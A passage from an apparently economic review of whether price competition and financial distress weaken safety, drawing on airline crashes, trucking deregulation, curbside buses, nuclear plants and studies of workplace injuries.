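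FAA inspectors in Atlanta could see that ValuJet was growing too fast. They began a special inspection in February 1996 and a week later stopped the airline from expanding. But none of the 306 inspections they had made by May 1 took place at a heavy-maintenance contractor. The FAA inspector for SabreTech, one of those contractors, was also responsible for 30 other companies. A report at FAA headquarters had suggested considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its license, but neither the Atlanta office nor ValuJet saw it until after the crash.

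ValuJet's fleet grew faster than the company could build an organization to look after it. A former senior vice president told investigators that he had found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth" when he joined in 1994. Old aircraft and thin profits, which critics of cheap airlines often pointed to, don't explain this crash. The 27-year-old DC-9 was in proper condition, according to the NTSB, and ValuJet was not a failing company, since it had agreed to buy 50 new jets seven months earlier.

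ValuJet stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA and returned in September with a much smaller fleet. The government banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft. The FAA told airlines to audit the contractors that did their heavy maintenance, and in 1998 it finally required fire detectors and extinguishers in cargo holds. Congress also removed the agency's duty to promote aviation, a duty that critics thought had made it too friendly to the airlines.

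### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. Alaska was an established company, and the crash involved lengthening the time between maintenance tasks, a money-saving practice that had looked harmless in Kennet's engine data.

The horizontal tail of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 moved up and down on a long screw turning inside a nut, and the nut's threads had worn away. NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication. The airline had lengthened the interval between greasings in several steps, from 500 flight hours in 1987 to eight months, or about 2,550 hours, in 1996. It had also lengthened the interval between checks for thread wear.

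The two changes made each other more dangerous. A single missed or careless greasing could now leave the threads dry for many months, and the nut could wear through before the next check. The NTSB listed both extensions, and the FAA's approval of each, as contributing causes. It also faulted the aircraft's design, which had no backup to hold the tail if the threads failed. An airline can learn from in-flight engine shutdowns that it has stretched a maintenance interval too far, because a second engine usually keeps running, but with the tail screw the first clear warning could be a crash.

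The FAA controlled these decisions loosely. Three weeks after the crash, The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) quoted Alaska's explanation that its interval rested on "demonstrated reliability". Another person in the article described the interval as whatever the airline and its inspector agreed made sense. The NTSB later found that the FAA had repeatedly approved extensions without good reason and that its supervision of Alaska had been deficient for years. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported that the NTSB's acting chairwoman said the FAA had "failed miserably".

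Longer intervals cut maintenance costs, but the Board's statement of the cause mentions neither cost nor competition. The long interval may not have been the only problem, either. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account of the accident, notes that dried residue had plugged the passage that carried grease to the screw. More frequent greasing would have given mechanics more chances to notice the blockage, but only if they did the job properly. Within weeks of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect these screws across the fleet and grease them every 650 flight hours, so individual airlines and their inspectors no longer decided how often to grease them.

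### Colgan Air Flight 3407

By the 2000s, separate regional companies flew many of the short flights that large American airlines sold. One of these companies, Colgan Air, was operating a flight to Buffalo as Continental Connection on February 12, 2009, when its turboprop crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. Passengers who had chosen Continental for its name were relying on Colgan's pilots and training, though they may never have heard of Colgan.

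The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach, Colgan Air, Inc* (2010) found nothing wrong with the aircraft. The pilots had let it slow down too much on the approach, and the control column shook to warn them that the wing was close to stalling, or losing lift. The captain pulled back on the column when he should have lowered the nose. This caused the stall, and he then overrode a device that was pushing the nose down.

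Both pilots had rested badly. AINonline (2010), an aviation news site, reported that the captain had logged into the company's computer at 3:10 that morning and that the first officer had come to Newark on an overnight flight. Pilots were sleeping in Colgan's crew room, which the company did not allow. ABC7 New York's *Pilots' low pay, long commutes probed in air crash* reported that NTSB member Kitty Higgins, speaking during the hearings, called the combination of commuting, pay levels and sleeping in crew rooms "a recipe for an accident".

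The argument is that low pay kept pilots from living near their base, so they commuted long distances, slept badly and made mistakes. The NTSB accepted only part of this argument, and none of its 46 findings mentions pay. It found that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but that nobody could determine how much it contributed. It held the pilots responsible for using their rest time badly, and Colgan for failing to address fatigue at a base where most pilots commuted.

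Another possible explanation is that the captain had never built a solid foundation in instrument flying, and Colgan had not corrected the weakness. Its electronic training records lacked the detail to show his pattern of poor results, and it had not used all the available information when it judged whether the pilots were suitable. Its training had also not prepared crews for an unexpected stall in this aircraft. Better records and extra training for weak pilots cost money, so Colgan may well have left these gaps to save money, but the NTSB did not say so.

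One finding, reminiscent of ValuJet, was that the FAA's standards for supervising fast-growing airlines still did not ensure that those airlines dealt with the problems caused by growth. In the 1990s, after a runway accident at another carrier, the NTSB had asked for closer surveillance of such airlines.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act. The Act ordered new limits on pilots' working hours and a shared database of their records, and it required ticket sellers to disclose which company would operate a flight. The FAA applied the new fatigue limits to passenger airlines from 2014 but exempted cargo airlines because it judged that the cost of including them would exceed the benefit. It did not complete the database rule until 2021.

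The most disputed provision raised the experience a new airline copilot needs from about 250 flight hours to 1,500, with reductions for military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, and the NTSB did not call for a higher minimum in its findings. Regional airlines argue that the rule worsened a pilot shortage and that pilots learn little about flying an airliner by towing banners in a small plane. Pilots' unions and the victims' families reply that experience matters and point to the long period that followed without a major crash.

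That run began in 2009, more than four years before the rule took effect in August 2013. New fatigue limits and better stall training arrived in the same period, so we can't tell from the accident record how much the 1,500-hour requirement contributed. Critics and supporters of the rule both recognize that it limits the supply of new pilots and so raises their pay. Because it applies to every passenger airline, no regional company can underbid another by hiring beginners.

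### The record since 2009

For almost 16 years after the Colgan crash, accidents on scheduled flights by American airlines under the FAA's large-carrier rules killed only two passengers, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Airlines set their own fares throughout, and low-cost airlines carried a much larger share of passengers than when ValuJet was flying. A safety buffer left over from before 1978 can hardly explain so few deaths, because the crews and aircraft of that era had long since retired.

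On January 29, 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army helicopter while landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In January 2026, the NTSB put the main blame on the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach that aircraft on the two paths could be as little as 75 feet apart vertically, and for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid one another. The FAA had ample warning, since its data showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

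Cost-cutting by the airline was not among the causes. Commercial pressure did play a smaller part. The NTSB found that the airlines' scheduling practices had helped strain the airport's controllers. Each airline gains by scheduling flights when passengers want them, but a government tower has to handle the resulting bunches of traffic. The jet also lacked a receiver that would have shown its pilots the helicopter's position more precisely. The NTSB had recommended such receivers for years, but the FAA had not required them, just as it had not required smoke detectors before the ValuJet crash.

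## Trucks, intercity buses and nuclear plants after deregulation

If price competition erodes safety in any industry, trucking is a likely one, because most people who die in truck crashes are in other vehicles. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, report in their review *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) that crashes involving tractor-trailers and similar trucks kill about 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles a year. A company choosing a carrier for its freight has little reason to pay extra to protect the people in other vehicles. In airline crashes, by contrast, most of the dead are passengers or crew, who have reason to avoid a careless airline.

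### Trucking after 1980

Until 1980, the Interstate Commerce Commission restricted which companies could carry freight between states, and carriers set prices jointly through rate bureaus. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened the industry to almost any company and encouraged carriers to compete on price, but left the safety rules in place. The number of licensed carriers rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 36,948 in 1986, according to figures cited in *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* (Alexander). Inflation-adjusted freight rates fell, and *Economic-Regulation and Highway Safety in the Trucking Industry* (Traynor and McCarthy, 1993) reports that most studies found downward pressure on wages too.

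Brock Adams, a former Secretary of Transportation, claimed that truck accidents had increased because carriers were saving on safety to stay competitive. The few statistical studies that Alexander reviewed suggested the opposite. One, by Moore, found that rates of accidents, injuries and deaths had fallen since 1980 even though trucks were driving many more miles. But Moore only compared one year with another, so a general improvement in safety could have hidden some harm, as with the airlines.

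Earlier researchers had asked whether lower freight rates left carriers with less money for safety. *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety* (Traynor and McCarthy, 1991) also modeled the Act's effects on route restrictions and on the total miles that firms drove. Deregulation can reduce mileage by letting trucks take more direct routes, but it can also increase mileage if cheaper freight leads to more shipments. Traynor and McCarthy used accident data to estimate the combined effect and found that deregulation had not made the highways less safe and might have made them safer.

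Later work by Moses and Savage makes it less likely that extra roadside inspections explain trucking's safety record after deregulation. Savage's *Empirical Research on Truck Safety* summarizes that work, reporting that the benefits of roadside inspections exceeded their costs only under the most favorable assumptions about how many crashes they prevented. Audits of companies' safety management did much better. Each year auditors singled out about 2,000 firms for correction, and those firms then lowered their crash rates by 43%. But the industry had tens of thousands of firms, so the audits could have offset only part of any widespread harm from competition.

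The smallest trucking firms crashed about twice as often as the largest. If most of the firms that entered after 1980 were small, deregulation probably let in some riskier operators, as it did in aviation. Savage also found that companies hauling their own goods had crash rates 20% lower than carriers for hire, and suggests that companies have a strong incentive to be careful when a crash would damage their own cargo.

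### Pay, hours and fatigue

Carriers pay nearly all long-distance drivers of full truckloads by the mile or by the load, and usually pay nothing for time spent waiting at a loading dock. Drivers whose rate per mile falls can protect their income by driving longer or faster. Deregulation could therefore cause crashes by lowering drivers' pay, even if no carrier cut maintenance or training.

Belzer and Sedo, in a study that the National Academies reviewed, estimated that the best-paid drivers would work about 60 hours a week and that drivers earning roughly 18% less per mile would work about 70. At the same speed, the ten extra hours would make up most of the lost pay, because 70 hours at 82% of the rate earn as much as 57.4 hours at the full rate. But their model explained only a small share of the differences in drivers' hours, and it relied on drivers' self-reported data.

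The most striking evidence on crashes comes from J.B. Hunt, a very large carrier whose crashes fell by about half after it raised drivers' pay by an average of 39% in the 1990s. But J.B. Hunt had previously hired mostly beginners, and the higher wage attracted experienced drivers. It also planned to keep only the safest of its existing drivers. The raise may therefore have given the company better drivers without making anyone drive more carefully. If the experienced drivers came from other carriers, safety across the industry improved little.

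A National Academies committee found "no convincing evidence" that the method or level of pay causes fatigue, and was equally unpersuaded that pay affects crashes. One study of 1998 data had linked higher pay to fewer crashes, but when researchers repeated it with 2018 data, carriers that paid above-average rates had more crashes.

The available data could hardly reveal an effect of pay on safety, so this doesn't show that pay is harmless. So few truckload drivers earn an hourly wage that researchers have almost nobody to compare with those paid by the mile. One survey asked drivers about their pay, experience and crashes, but it relied on self-reports, and no dataset combines all the important facts about drivers, carriers and crashes. Safe, experienced drivers tend to get better-paid work, and well-managed companies may both pay more and have fewer crashes, so pay and safety could be linked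 even if pay had no effect. Randomly assigning drivers to different pay schemes would solve this problem, but nobody has done it.

Scott and Nyaga, whose work the National Academies also describe, found that self-employed drivers were especially likely to exceed the legal hours when freight prices were high. This complicates the theory that competition causes violations by driving prices down. Low prices can give drivers a reason to work too long because they are short of money, but high prices can too, because an extra trip pays unusually well.

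### The electronic logging rule

Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since the 1930s. Levinson writes in *'Data Driven' Review* that ever since, truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the limits when money was at stake. Drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. In a 1992 survey of 1,249 long-haul drivers, about three-quarters admitted that they regularly broke the rules.

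On December 18, 2017, the government began requiring nearly all tractor-trailers to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. The limits on drivers' hours stayed the same, so the change mainly made violations harder to hide.

*Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019) uses data on millions of inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed electronic logging devices years earlier, and eight of them served as the comparison group. Weather and other factors common to all trucks should have affected both groups, so a change only among the smaller carriers would suggest that the mandate had an effect.

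Violations of the hours rules fell at carriers of every size. The National Academies reproduce the rates from a later version of the study.

| Size of carrier | Hours violations per 100 inspections, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One truck | about 11 | about 6 |
| 21 to 100 trucks | just over 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Largest carriers | 1 to 2 | about 1 |

The federal regulator's own figures were much lower but also fell, from 1.17% of inspections with at least one violation to 0.77%.

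Drivers for small carriers also began to drive less safely. A University of Arkansas summary of the study reports that one-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

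Drivers who start obeying the legal limit of 11 hours of driving in a shift might speed more to avoid losing pay. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, at 60 miles an hour, must now average more than 65 to cover the same distance and earn the same pay. Customers' schedules also push drivers to speed. Beilock estimated that between 33% and 43% of drivers hauling produce or refrigerated loads out of Florida would have to speed to arrive on time if they kept to the legal hours.

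Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, borrow the term "offense displacement" from criminology for this kind of shift. The mandate made one way of saving time riskier, but drivers still had the same reason to save it, so some turned to methods the device did not monitor. Even the hours record has a gap, because the device automatically captures only driving. A driver can still log two hours of unpaid loading as rest and keep more of the working day for driving.

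The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on speeding. Each year, about 55,000 crashes that kill or injure someone involve tractor-trailers or similar trucks. Even if all 1,844 crashes that the mandate was officially forecast to prevent were of that kind, they would make up only about 3% of that total. Such a small improvement could easily go undetected in less than nine months of data after the mandate. Scott and colleagues showed that drivers changed how they broke the law, but it is still uncertain whether faster driving cancelled out the benefit of more rest.

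### Curbside buses

The Bus Regulatory Reform Act of 1982 made it easier for companies to start intercity bus services and set their own fares. The best-known challenge to the established companies came in 1997, when operators in New York's Chinatown began running intercity buses from the street instead of a terminal. Their first passengers were mostly restaurant workers and other Chinese immigrants, according to the City of New York's *Chinatown Bus Study*. Low fares later attracted many other travelers. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety report warns of 'curbside' buses* (2011) reported that large companies had copied the idea, with Greyhound creating BoltBus and Coach USA Megabus.

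In March 2011 a curbside bus running between New York and a Connecticut casino crashed in the Bronx, killing 15 of the 33 people aboard. The NTSB's *Report on Curbside Motorcoach Safety* then compared the 71 interstate carriers it classed as curbside with conventional carriers. According to MPR News' *Curbside buses have higher fatal accident rate* (2011), the Board found that curbside carriers had 1.4 fatal accidents per 100 vehicles between January 2005 and March 2011, and conventional carriers had 0.2. Newspapers reported that curbside buses were seven times as likely to have a fatal accident.

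Jim Epstein, a journalist at *Reason*, a magazine that favors limited government, obtained the accident data and found serious errors. Of the 37 fatal accidents the Board attributed to curbside carriers, 30 did not involve curbside buses, and 24 of those 30 involved Greyhound buses. *Reason*'s *Government Offers Weak Defense of Bogus Study that Fueled Chinatown Bus Closings* describes a second problem. The Board averaged the companies' individual rates, giving a company with three buses the same weight as one with 1,515.

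The small company, Virginia Seagull Travel, had one fatal accident, in which its bus struck a man lying on a dark highway. Investigators did not hold the company responsible. Its fleet was so small that this one accident gave it a rate of 35 fatal accidents per 100 buses. The large company had 21 fatal accidents and a rate of about 1.3. The simple average of the two rates is about 18, but together the companies had 22 fatal accidents and 1,518 buses, a rate of about 1.4.

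The Board replied that moving the misclassified companies to the other group did not change its conclusion. That is a poor defense, because the recalculation used the same averaging method, which gives all 24 of Greyhound's accidents no more weight than a three-bus company's single accident. Its spokesman also said the Board had never called the difference statistically significant. Only seven of the fatal accidents involved curbside buses, too few to show whether their passengers were in more danger.

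The NTSB also found that inspectors ordered curbside drivers off the road more often for fatigue or for failing to meet driver requirements, and that curbside carriers had a disproportionate share of logbook violations. Epstein dismissed these results too, because they relied on the same classification. But if the misclassified carriers had ordinary records, including them among the curbside companies would have narrowed the measured gap in violations, so the true gap could be larger. The Board also found that some curbside carriers had very good safety records, so low fares and street-corner stops did not always mean careless operation.

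Market discipline was weak in this industry because a company could abandon a bad name. WNYC's *Fed Study Says Small Curbside Bus Companies Have More Accidents* described operators that "reincarnate" under new names after inspectors order them off the road, and that sell tickets through the same online broker. Klein and Leffler's theory depends on the threat of lost future sales, which is weak against such companies because passengers cannot avoid an operator they don't recognize.

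Regulators also had trouble keeping up. The NTSB found that inspectors had too many companies to review, that new operators had to meet few requirements to get a license, and that the law prohibited routine inspections of buses during a trip. The government eventually closed 26 Chinatown bus operations, according to AsAmNews' *Feds Defend Study Which Led to Shutdown of 26 Chinatown Bus Companies* (2013).

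### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

For four decades, utilities owned all of America's nuclear power plants, and state regulators let them charge prices that covered their costs plus a return on their investment. In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities then transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity at wholesale market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

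*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that remained under price control. This difference-in-differences design removes lasting differences between the two groups and trends that affected every plant, such as a general improvement in equipment. It assumes that the two groups' safety records would otherwise have changed in parallel.

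Nuclear disasters are too rare to compare across plants, so Hausman used milder events. Hausman's (2014) article for the London School of Economics lists unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at plants that moved to competitive markets, relative to plants that did not. The estimates were imprecise because even these events are uncommon, and Hausman describes the safety record of the competitive plants as "if anything, better".

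The new owners also ran their plants more. Davis and Wolfram found that the transfers increased generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. More running time gives a plant more chances to malfunction, so a company that only ran its reactors more should have had more incidents.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side reported that it got worse. With so few incidents, though, a small deterioration would also be hard to detect.

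Hausman attributes any improvement to the large amount of revenue a competitive plant loses after an unsafe event. If a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 on each above its running costs, a ten-day shutdown would cost the owner $4.8 million in profit, plus repairs. Better maintenance can therefore pay for itself even if the owner cares only about money. A utility under price control had a weaker incentive because its regulators set prices to cover its costs.

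When a reactor malfunctions, the plant often stops earning revenue immediately. Trucking lacks this connection between a minor safety failure and an immediate loss, because a carrier is still paid in full when a tired driver arrives without crashing.

A nuclear operator can also have an incentive to keep a reactor running when it should stop for repairs, because a shutdown loses revenue. Hausman's explanation therefore depends on a strict regulator with the power to shut down an unsafe plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had that power over both groups of reactors and kept its own inspectors at the plants. These inspectors could look for problems before an accident, while highway inspectors see a given truck only occasionally.

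The incentive to avoid shutdowns is also a poor guide to the risk of the worst accidents. Hausman points out that the law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so the owner has too little reason to prevent one. Fires and malfunctions are probably some indication of that risk, but nobody can measure it directly. Hausman also warns that the result may not hold at a plant about to close, because its owner expects no more operating profits and so has less reason to pay for repairs.

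## Do firms short of money cut safety? Airlines, trucking and shipping

Firms in financial distress, meaning that losses, heavy debt or a shortage of cash threaten their survival, may drop safety practices they would otherwise keep. A nuclear plant about to close is an extreme case of this problem.

### Why distress might weaken safety

The simplest reason for a firm to cut safety is a lack of cash. Maintenance and training cost money now but pay off slowly, through fewer accidents and lawsuits, while lenders expect payment on a fixed date. Malcolm Wardlaw, a finance researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, accepted that injuries cost firms money in the long run but said that "on a quarter-to-quarter basis, those debts have to be paid" (Insurance Journal, 2016).

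A good reputation is also worth less to a firm that may not survive to use it. In the earlier example based on Shapiro's model, careful production cost $100 and careless production $80, and a price of $101 kept the firm honest if customers always discovered cheating after one period. Now suppose the owners think the firm has a 20% chance of closing before the next period. At 5% interest, an extra profit of *m* per period is worth only *m* / (1 − 0.8/1.05) = 4.2*m* today, down from 21*m*. Cheating once brings in *m* + $20, so the firm stays honest only if *m* is at least $6.25, which requires a price of at least $106.25. A struggling firm can rarely raise its price.

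Limited liability adds a third reason, because shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. Suppose an overhaul costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million crash by one percentage point. It prevents an average of $5 million in harm, so uninsured owners with $1 billion at stake would pay for it. If past losses have reduced their stake to $50 million, they can lose only that much in a crash. The overhaul then saves them an average of $0.5 million, less than it costs, so they have a financial reason to skip it. Lenders and victims would bear most of the loss.

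Healthy firms can limit their losses in the same way. Vuillemey found that in 2020 about 90% of the registered owners of the world's larger ships were companies that owned only one ship. If that ship causes a disaster, victims may be unable to claim against the parent company's other ships. So a rich shipping group can have some of the incentives of a poor one.

Debt could also make a firm safer by forcing its managers to run it more efficiently. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* that theory alone cannot settle whether debt makes an airline more or less safe.

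### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits. Rose also adjusted for differences in routes and experience, and for changes that affected every airline.

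A 5-percentage-point rise in an airline's profit margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal accidents. The estimate for all accidents just missed statistical significance at the usual 95% level. Bad managers might both lose money and neglect safety, which would link profits to accidents even if a shortage of money had no effect. To account for this, Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. The link became stronger and more precise, so lasting differences in management quality cannot explain it.

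The effect varied with the size of the airline. The table converts Rose's estimates into the effect of a 5-point rise in the margin. All the estimates compare each airline with itself over time. Incidents are hazardous events that do not cause death, serious injury or major damage.

| Size of airline | Accidents the next year, 1957–86 | Reported incidents the next year, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000 flights a year) | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
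| Medium | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Large (over 225,000 flights a year) | 3% fewer, possibly chance | 4% more |

The differences in accidents between the size groups could be due to chance, but the differences in incidents were too large for that. Struggling airlines may also report a smaller share of their incidents, in which case the true effect at small and medium airlines is larger than the table shows. Rose suggests that the largest airlines could borrow more easily or that the FAA watched them more closely. Even the "small" airlines were large for the industry, because the data left out commuter airlines.

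Earlier studies, including one by Devra Golbe in 1986, had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, but they were too small to rule one out. The airlines in Rose's data averaged 1.35 accidents a year, so ten of them would have about 135 in a decade. A total of that size typically varies by about 12, or 9%, through chance alone, which is more than the effect Rose found for an ordinary swing in profits. The earlier studies may also have missed an effect because they covered only the trunk airlines, the established long-distance carriers. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines either.

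Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) found a different result in data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, an airline's accident risk was highest when its profits were close to a target based on its recent performance. The risk fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. The pattern held for 915 accidents, some as minor as a baggage cart hitting a plane, and again for 5,829 incidents.

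Rose's result fits an airline that cannot afford safety, while Madsen's suggests one trying to reach a target. An airline slightly below its target can reach it by delaying some spending, but one far below cannot, so it gains less from trying. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit, and thinks people take more risks when a target is within reach, often without noticing.

Rose's and Madsen's results could both be partly right, because Rose measures an airline's profits and Madsen measures how far those profits are from the airline's target. An airline that has lost money for years may be close to a very low target, while a rich airline may be far below a high target after one bad year. The results do conflict when an airline's profits suddenly collapse, since Rose's estimates imply more accidents and Madsen's imply fewer. If Madsen is right, regulators who watch only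 the financially weakest airlines will miss some of the danger, because a profitable airline can also be close to its target.

Financial weakness can even make an airline more cautious after a disaster. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes research on how airlines around the world changed their fleets after an accident destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased aircraft sales by 55%, and those with high profits by 29%. The researchers argue that a financially weak airline is less able to survive a scandal, so it replaces suspect aircraft sooner. But selling aircraft also raises cash, so some of these sales may have had little to do with safety.

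Senior managers decide whether to sell aircraft after a crash, and the public can see what they do, but outsiders rarely notice a postponed overhaul. A financially weak airline might therefore replace the aircraft passengers have read about and still save money on maintenance. The researchers suggest that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere in the company.

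### Trucking companies' accounts

Trucking should offer a good test because it was deregulated later than aviation and has far more companies, but few of them publish detailed accounts. Corsi, Barnard and Gibney (2002), in *Motor Carrier Industry Profile*, matched the accounts of about 700 trucking companies, including most of the largest, to federal safety records. Of the 656 that government reviewers had recently rated, the 553 rated satisfactory spent an average of 97 cents per dollar of revenue, while the 103 rated lower spent $1.04. The satisfactory companies earned 5% on their assets, and the others lost 2%.

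The companies' finances were less clearly related to individual safety measures than to their ratings. None of the measures for drivers, vehicles, crashes or safety management had a statistically significant correlation with the ratio of costs to revenue. Return on assets had a correlation of −0.064 with the overall crash score, which would account for about 0.4% of the variation in that score. Crashes and fines cost money, so even the clear difference in ratings does not show whether poor finances led to poor safety or the other way round.

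A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates in the United States* (1992), examined the effect of deregulation more directly. It compared the link between trucking companies' finances and their preventable accidents before deregulation (1975–76) and after it (1985–86). The theory was that hard competition would lead companies short of money to cut costs in dangerous ways, but that union contracts would stop some of them from changing work rules. The link should therefore have grown most at nonunion companies.

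In fact, the link between money and safety grew stronger at union companies and at those that used owner-operators (drivers who own their trucks), and weaker at nonunion companies. The first two changes support the idea that competition made money matter more for safety, but the third contradicts it. Together, the results give no sign that union contracts protected safety as the theory predicted. The link may have weakened at nonunion companies because the most distressed ones had already gone out of business by 1985, leaving fewer such firms to study.

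### Freight rates and lost ships

Moving a ship to a flag of convenience saves its owner money. Vuillemey tested whether owners did this more often when they were short of money, using the full histories of 1,715 large ships that went out of service between 2000 and 2019.

One test used the Baltic Dry Index, a standard measure of freight prices in shipping. Owners were more likely to move a ship to a flag of convenience in months when freight rates were low, and the result was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test. This comes close to measuring competitive pressure, because low rates reduce every shipowner's income at once. But the test could not separate the effect of freight rates from the effects of other things that changed over time, such as how actively open registries sought customers.

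Vuillemey's other test, described earlier, covered companies that had just lost a ship at sea. In the next three months, the probability that such a company would re-register another of its ships rose by 0.9 percentage points. The probability that it would choose a flag of convenience rose by 0.5 points under a narrow definition of such flags. Under a broader definition, it rose by only 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

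The evidence from sinkings is suggestive at best, since even the two larger increases were significant only at the 90% level. Money may not be the only motive, because a sinking can bring closer attention from the country where the company registers its ships, and an owner might change flags to escape it. Both tests measure where owners registered their ships, not how well they maintained them or how many accidents followed.

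### Workplace injuries and sudden changes in cash

Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes or sinkings, so researchers can detect smaller effects. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) combined government injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. This was larger than existing estimates of how much injuries change after government inspections that lead to fines. Injuries were not linked to later changes in debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

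Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Companies affected | Injuries, compared with similar workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 law cut the tax on bringing foreign profits home from 35% to 5.25% | Those with foreign profits | Fell |
| Credit dried up in 2007 and 2008 | Those with large debts falling due | Rose |
| Oil prices rose and fell between 2002 and 2009 | Oil companies, at their workplaces outside the oil business | Fell when oil prices were high |

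To compare the events, Cohn and Wardlaw used each one to estimate how injuries would respond to a large change in cash flow, equal to about 15% of a company's assets. They estimated that an increase of that size would reduce injuries by 8.7%, based on the tax cut, or 8.4%, based on oil prices. An equal decrease would raise injuries by 11.9%, based on the credit crisis.

Each test has weaknesses. Injuries at the companies with large debts falling due were already following a different trend before the credit crisis, and the oil test covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But the weaknesses differ between tests, and all three results are in the same direction. They are the best evidence here that a shortage of money itself causes accidents, because the companies' own safety decisions did not cause the windfalls and shortages.

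An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that companies may save money in ways that injure people without breaking any rule. Studies that measure safety by violations can miss such cuts.

Lenders can also push a company to cut costs before it runs out of cash. Loan contracts often include covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt, and lenders gain more control over a company that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that cost-cutting after such breaches made workplaces less safe.

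A profitable company can also make such cuts. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP as a whole was making large profits at the time, but a plant manager with a fixed budget can still be short of money.

### How much of this is competition?

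Competition can cause financial distress by lowering prices, but it is only one of many causes. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, found that accidents and incidents across the American airline industry increased with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility. Stamolampros tested whether managers' decisions or stress among staff explained this, using safety violations as a proxy for the first and employees' online reviews for the second. The evidence suggested that managers' decisions were the reason. Because the figures are industry-wide, they cannot show whether the airlines under the most financial strain had the extra accidents.

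The link between money and safety also seems to predate fare competition. More than two-thirds of the years in Rose's data came before 1978, when the government still controlled fares. When Rose divided the data into ten-year periods before and after deregulation, lower profits were associated with more accidents in both, although neither result was precise enough to be conclusive by itself. Rose therefore did not treat the finding as an argument against deregulation. It would be an argument against deregulation only if deregulation had lowered airlines' profits and airlines had not previously been spending more than necessary on safety.

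Rose's estimates also help explain how competition could weaken safety at some airlines without showing up in the national accident record. If competition lowered every airline's margin by 5 percentage points, accidents would rise by about 5%, and fatal accidents by perhaps 15% to 20%. If flying otherwise became 7% safer each year, as in Barnett's worldwide figures, that improvement would offset even the larger increase in less than three years.

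## Will buyers pay for safety? Carmakers, airbags and crash ratings

Even a firm short of money has a reason to keep a safety practice if customers will pay for it. The car market is a good test of whether they will, because carmakers have often sold safety devices as separately priced options. Sales of these options give a rough measure of *w*, the extra price buyers pay for safety, in the earlier condition *w* + *s*·*h* ≥ *c*.

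### From Ford's 1956 campaign to the 1966 Act

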